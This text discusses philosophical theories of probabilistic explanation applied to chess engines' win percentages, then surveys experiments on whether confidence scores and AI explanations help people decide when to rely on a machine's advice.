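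Untreated syphilis passes the test as an explanation of Jones's paresis, because nothing else causes paresis and Jones would not have developed it without syphilis. The explanation works even for someone who doesn't know the 25% figure. Woodward therefore accepts that the syphilis explains Jones's paresis but denies that the probability plays any part in the explanation. The theories also disagree about Smith, who had untreated syphilis and did not develop paresis.

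| Theory | Jones's paresis (a 25% chance) | Smith's escape (a 75% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel | No explanation | Explained only if 75% counts as high enough |
| Salmon | Explained by the relevant factors | Explained equally well by the same factors |
| Railton | Explained if the process involves real chance and we know the mechanism | The same |
| Woodward | Explained by the syphilis, whatever the probability | Not explained by the syphilis |

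Woodward's judgments seem closest to what most people would say. It would be odd to tell Smith that he stayed healthy because he had syphilis.

His test has an awkward consequence for chess. Suppose paresis had a second cause that produced it 10% of the time, and syphilis raised the chance to 35%. If Jones had both, we could no longer be sure that syphilis was responsible, because he might have developed paresis without it. Similarly, a player who chooses A and wins might have won with B, which had a 55% chance of winning. If A won 62 of 100 games and B would have won 55 of them, choosing A made the difference in at least seven of the 62 wins and at most 45, but we can't tell which ones from the percentages.

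### The engine's choice

If the engine always plays the move with the highest number, it chose A because A has 62% and B has 55%. This explanation is not probabilistic, because the rule and the two numbers determine the move.

All the theories can accept that the engine played A because A had the higher number. The choice was certain, which is enough for Hempel and for Jeffrey's exception. A's higher number is statistically relevant in Salmon's sense because it raises the chance that the engine plays A from zero to 100%. The engine's rule for choosing moves is the mechanism Railton wants. Railton also notes that probabilities that only describe what we know can cause beliefs, and here such a number causes a move.

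Woodward doubts that anyone can intervene on a probability itself, as opposed to the things it depends on. But the 62% estimate is also a number stored in the computer's memory, and a programmer could make the engine play B by changing it to 50% just before the engine moved.

The number that determines the move depends on the engine. Stockfish chooses by its internal scores, so altering the displayed number would not change its move. The displayed number reflects the internal score as a barometer reading reflects air pressure. Leela chooses by how many times its search visited each move, so its choice need not be the move with the highest expected score.

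Even where the probability explains the choice, the player can still ask why A got 62%. Answering that would require examining the search and the network.

### The player's choice

The number can also give the player a good reason to choose A, as long as it is well calibrated for games like the player's own. Seven extra wins in 100 games are worth having even if the player does not know where they come from. Railton writes that "nothing works like a barometer for predicting the weather", and a sailor who stays in port because the barometer has fallen acts sensibly, even though its fall does not explain the storm.

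Someone deciding what to play needs a justification, and these philosophers did not design their theories to provide one. Hempel distinguishes how strongly someone should believe that an event will happen from why it happened, and admits that he confused the two in earlier work. Woodward likewise says that reasonable degrees of belief can justify expecting an outcome but do not explain it. Someone who rejects "A scores 62%" as an explanation can therefore still accept it as advice.

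The sailor needs only a forecast, because staying in port does not affect the weather. The player needs to know what would happen after each move, and an engine's numbers are suitable because the engine works that out. A database showing that people who chose A won 62% of their games would be a weaker reason to play A, since stronger players might choose it more often. The pneumonia model failed in a related way, because the low risk it predicted for patients with asthma depended on treatment they would not have received at home.

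### Why A is better

If "better" just means that a move has a higher expected score, then "Move A is better because it scores 62%" repeats the claim instead of explaining it. The player already knows that move A scores more and wants to know what about the position makes this true.

Suppose A's advantage comes from keeping Black's knight away from f4, where it would attack White's king. Each theory can accommodate this reason. Hempel also recognised explanations that derive a particular probability from a more general statistical law, so he could start from a law about how much a knight on such a square reduces White's chances. For Salmon, the knight's access to f4 would be the relevant factor, and for Railton, the attack on the king would be the mechanism. On Woodward's view, A's advantage depends on the knight, because the advantage would disappear if the knight could not reach f4 after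 either move. In all four accounts, the difference between 62% and 55% is what needs explaining.

### What comparisons can reveal

A defender of probabilities could reply that it is unfair to judge them one at a time. Somebody who can ask the engine for many numbers can find out what matters without looking inside it. To test the idea about the knight, a coach could edit the position and run the engine again. The results might look like this:

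| Position | Move A | Move B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 62% | 55% | 7 points |
| Black's knight moved to a square far from f4 | 64% | 64% | 0 points |
| One of Black's pawns moved forward a square | 61% | 54% | 7 points |

Moving the knight removes A's advantage, and moving the pawn does not. The coach now has good evidence for the explanation, all of it from expected scores. The same method works for other systems, and the EU's highest court suggested something like it for credit scores.

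This is the best argument for treating probabilities as explanations, and it is largely right about how useful they are. Woodward's theory even supports it, because he believes probabilities can be explained. Physicists can calculate how a particle's chance of passing through a barrier changes with the barrier's height and the particle's energy, and for him that explains the chance. The coach's table does the same for A's advantage on a small scale. But the knight explains the advantage, and the percentages are measurements that helped the coach find that explanation.

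The coach also has to choose the changes carefully. Taking Black's knight off the board would be a bad test, because White would then be a piece ahead and might score 98% after either move. The difference between the moves would almost vanish even if the knight was never going to f4.

Changing an input is also harder to interpret outside chess. As with the pneumonia and credit models, it shows what the output depends on but not what would happen to the person. In chess it is a much better guide to what would happen, because the edited position follows the same rules as the original and a strong engine can work out how the game would continue.

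### One number for many reasons

The best argument against giving the number alone is that very different positions can share it. White might have an expected score of 62% because of an attack on the king, an extra pawn in a quiet endgame, or a trap that most opponents fall into. In the first position White should probably keep the queens, and in the second White might want to exchange them. A player who knows only the 62% cannot tell which kind of position it is.

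A higher probability would not explain any more. Woodward imagines someone who asks why an ice cube is melting in warm water and is told that ice cubes in warm water are overwhelmingly likely to melt. He thinks this answer only makes the puzzle more general, because the person now wonders why all the other ice cubes melt too. Similarly, a player who cannot see why A is good would still not see why after learning that it wins 99% of the time.

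Most philosophers who have written on the subject disagree with Woodward and accept that probabilities can explain events. Michael Strevens gives the example of a gas confined to one side of a box by a partition. When somebody removes the partition, the gas spreads through the whole box, which is extremely probable according to statistical mechanics. Strevens argues that physicists accepted the theory because it explained such events. Woodward replies that they could accept it because its probabilities were correct. He adds that the theory also shows that the probability is high because almost every arrangement of the molecules leads to the gas spreading out.

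Hayley Clatterbuck defends explanations by low probabilities with an example from genetics. Two brown-eyed parents who each carry the gene for blue eyes have a 25% chance of having a blue-eyed child. If they do, Clatterbuck thinks the 25% helps to explain it. Woodward answers that we also know the child must have inherited the blue-eyed gene from both parents, and that this is what explains the eye colour. Chess players have even more information after a game. If White plays A and wins, all the moves are on record, and the explanation may be that Black overlooked a threat on move 30.

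Someone could still hold that fitting an event into a familiar pattern is one of several kinds of explanation. Woodward objects that if several incompatible standards are all acceptable, calling a theory explanatory says little in its favor. But patterns can be useful. A player who loses after A learns from the 62% that this happens 38 times in 100, and so need not assume that A was a mistake. The player can tell whether the loss was unusual, but still doesn't know why it happened.

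### Chance and uncertainty

These theories were mostly about chance in the world, but the rules of chess involve no chance. They determine whether each position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw under perfect play. An engine's 62% may be a prediction about players who make mistakes, or it may reflect uncertainty about a result that is already fixed, and often it is a mixture of the two.

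Letting the engine search for longer shows the uncertainty. Its probability for A might drop from 62% to 50%, even though the position has not changed. By contrast, a uranium nucleus's chance of decaying in the next year stays at about one in 6.5 billion, however long a physicist studies it.

Railton's theory does not apply to this kind of uncertainty. "If something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance," he writes. He accepts that this probably excludes gambling devices, insurance tables and weather forecasts, because their probabilities seem to come from causes that people do not know or cannot control. It would presumably exclude credit scores and pneumonia risks too. Railton thinks people can keep using such numbers but should stop treating them as explanations.

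He also reports that Hempel came to accept a similar limit on his own theory. If so, even a 99% probability of winning would not explain a win in Hempel's sense, unless the remaining 1% was due to real chance. The limit also casts doubt on the penicillin example, since patients who recover quickly may well differ in unknown ways from those who do not.

Salmon's theory is more flexible because he allowed people to use groups that they cannot divide any further in practice, such as tosses of a coin, even if a complete description of each toss would predict how it landed. Games between ordinary players could count as such a group, although under perfect play every game from the position would have the same result and there would be nothing to explain statistically. The explanation for ordinary games would be provisional, because somebody might later find another factor that separates wins from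 losses.

Woodward's approach is affected least, because he asks what would have been different if something had changed, and that question makes sense whether or not chance is involved. Sometimes the answer requires no probability. If move A forces a win and move B gives up the win, A is better because of the winning line, and the engine's 62% only means that it has not searched far enough to be sure.

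With draws allowed again, A and B might instead both lead to a draw under perfect play. A's seven-point advantage would then come entirely from mistakes. To explain that advantage, the coach would have to find out why mistakes are more likely after one move than after the other. For example, White might have only one safe reply after B but several after A. The engine could display the same 62% and 55% in both cases.

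## Experiments on showing people probabilities or explanations

A player may play better even when told only that a move scores 62%. Researchers have tested the same idea on other tasks by giving some people a machine's answer with a probability and others the answer with an explanation, then counting how often each group decides correctly. Both the probability and the explanation are supposed to help people judge when to follow the machine.

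### When overriding the machine pays

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

Suppose a person and a machine face the same 100 yes-or-no decisions. Alone, the person gets 70 right and the machine gets 80. They agree on 70 decisions and are right on 60 of them. On the other 30, the machine is right 20 times and the person ten. Compared with always following the machine, each override gains a correct decision if the person was right and loses one if the machine was right.

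| What the person does in the 30 disagreements | Overrides that fix a mistake | Overrides that cause one | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Never follows it | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Overrides it 12 times at random | 4 | 8 | 76 |
| Overrides it 12 times, mostly when it is wrong | 8 | 4 | 84 |
| Overrides it only when it is wrong | 10 | 0 | 90 |

The people in the third and fourth rows agree with the machine equally often, but only one of them outperforms it. The number of agreements is therefore a poor measure of how well someone uses advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) instead separates four outcomes: following right advice, following wrong advice, overriding right advice and overriding wrong advice.

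A confidence score could help if it were low in the ten cases that the person can fix. But a well-calibrated score of 55% still means that the machine is more likely to be right than wrong. If the decision is yes-or-no and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, someone who has no information beyond what the machine used has no reason to override it.

### Confidence scores and highlighted words

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants practised on 20 records and then judged 40 more. They made their own prediction first, then chose between it and the model's. Half the participants saw a confidence score, given as the number of times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

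Participants who saw the model's confidence scores switched to its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see the scores switched about equally often at every confidence level. Yet the scores did not make the final decisions more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model was right 75% of the time. The model also did better than participants at every confidence level, so people who rejected a low-confidence prediction tended to replace it with a less accurate one.

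In a second experiment, coloured bars showed how much each fact about the person raised or lowered the prediction. These explanations did not improve people's choice of when to switch or their accuracy. Only nine people saw them, so this result alone is weak evidence that such explanations don't work.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people for a much larger test. They had noticed that in earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, the machine would have done better without the person. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with help 75% and the machine alone 87%. Anything that made people follow that machine more often would have raised their score, so Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the machine were about equally good.

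Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Everyone who had a machine's help saw its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had most influenced the machine's answer. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the machine got 84%. People got 89% right when they saw the machine's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words.

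People working with the machine did better than either did alone on all three tasks, but showing explanations was not significantly better than showing the machine's confidence score. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the machine's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Another version explained the second most likely answer whenever confidence was low. People then agreed with the machine's low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not rise.

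### Pooling the experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people helped by AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference, and the paper suggested that other researchers give these features less attention.

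Whether people or the machine were better at the task mattered far more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the machine was better, the combination did worse than the machine alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Both patterns appeared in one of the included studies, where the machine was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People sorting pictures of birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the machine. People spotting fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

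Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten had conditions where participants were told the correct answer after each decision. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero.

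This comparison is between different studies, none of which varied the feedback. This matters because in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants who got feedback beat the machine whether they also saw explanations or only a confidence score.

A newer experiment also suggests that feedback is not a complete remedy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or whether pupils would pass a course, with help from the language model GPT-4o. Some saw only the model's prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone learned the right answer after each decision. The neutral explanations made people follow the model significantly more often, but no style made them more accurate. The increase in agreement was at least as large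 when the model was wrong as when it was right.

Twenty decisions may be too few to learn from. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so a typical participant saw around six mistakes, which may not have had anything recognisable in common.

### Explanations that people can check

A language model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, so the explanation's usefulness depends on whether the user can tell a good argument from a bad one.

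In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight hard factual questions each and showed them an AI's answers, which were right half the time. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. The last column of the table applies the same rates of agreement to an AI that is right 90% of the time.

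| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's accuracy | Accuracy if the AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

In the experiment, explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources did so only when it was right. Sources without an explanation worked best. With a more accurate AI that was right 90% of the time, an explanation would help more than sources, because there would be fewer mistakes to catch. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about explanations by choosing AIs of different accuracy. With the more accurate AI, however, people would do best to follow every answer.

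Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. People could also check the sources, but 189 of the 308 never opened one.

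In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent success for explanations. They gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, choosing the questions so that six of the answers were right. Each student saw one of four displays.

| What the students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Accuracy |
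|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who saw the AI's own explanations scored higher than the AI's 60%. The probabilities helped little because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study, where they had not helped either.

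The pattern was different on visual puzzles, where the students who saw probabilities for every option did best of the 100 tested, with 60.5%. They corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who read a language model's explanation. Each display was shown to only 20 students, so chance could account for these differences. The probabilities for the puzzles also came from another model, which spread them more widely over the options, so the two experiments differ in more than the task. The task may still matter, because a written explanation is easier to check against an LSAT passage than against a grid of pictures.

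Other evidence fits the idea that people need something to check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12% in a question-answering task. But people often don't check. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested chains of reasoning with deliberate errors and found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion.

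Trust is a poor measure of whether explanations help. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found that people trust explainable systems moderately more. According to *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), greater trust and a feeling of understanding may partly account for the over-reliance that explanations produce. Cohen and colleagues gave 27 students visual puzzles and showed them an AI's answer, then its explanation. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed their confidence. Seeing the explanation then made them more confident without improving their accuracy.

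### How sure a language model sounds

A chatbot generates a statement like "I'm 90% sure" the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so the percentage may not show how likely the answer is to be right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* compared 12 models, all now old. Their average stated confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. A user deciding which answers to override would learn almost nothing from a difference that small. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found that neither ChatGPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5, both newer models, was reliably more confident about its correct answers.

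A language model's internal values can indicate whether its answer is correct better than the confidence it states. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the probability it gives to its chosen answer can serve as a confidence score. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence for every model tested, though only slightly for GPT-4o. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could also read a well-calibrated estimate from a model's internal values when nobody had asked it about confidence.

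Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of the models' internal confidence reaches users. Across their experiments, 301 people read language models' answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities would rank a right answer above a wrong one about 75–78% of the time. People reading the models' ordinary explanations did so about 59–60% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

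People gave lower estimates when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". The researchers then simulated a model whose wording accurately reflects its uncertainty by keeping only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. With these responses, people were clearly better at recognising which answers to doubt.

Hedging must be selective to achieve this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people who saw hedged answers accepted less advice but were no more accurate. Explaining the AI's uncertainty may add little to stating it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but explaining its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they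 relied on the AI.

### Doubting an answer without having a better one

In Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, people's own answers did not improve even when the model's doubt was worded accurately. The questions were hard and most participants were not experts. When they replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Zhang and colleagues' participants could also tell which predictions were doubtful but had no better predictions of their own.

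The expertise that matters is therefore knowledge of the cases that the machine gets wrong, which a professional title doesn't guarantee. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant had no significant effect, but that whether people were better than the machine at the task had a large one. People who are much worse than the machine at the task may benefit from explanations for a different reason, which is that explanations lead them to follow the machine more. This might be why *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that explanations were associated with more accurate decisions among lay readers of radiology reports.

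Outside the laboratory, a person who doubts an AI's answer can often do something other than accept it or guess. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI systems that recommended drug doses or placed students in courses. They listed 60 things these people would do with information from such a system, including opening the patient's record, calling a pharmacist and talking to a student's caregiver. The interviews recorded intentions, so they cannot show that anyone would decide better. But they suggest that a low confidence score could be more useful in a hospital than in an experiment that offers only two choices, because the doctor can get more evidence.

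A computer can also use the score directly. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves achieved 60.5%. The calculation was done afterwards on the same students' answers, so the rule still needs to be tested on new people.

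The stakes in these experiments were low, and every mistake counted the same. Zhang and colleagues paid five cents for a correct decision and deducted two for a wrong one, while Cohen and colleagues paid ten shekels for each correct answer. This scoring does not capture one of the main advantages of a probability over a bare prediction. People can set their own threshold for acting on a probability, as the commuter and the builder do with a rain forecast.
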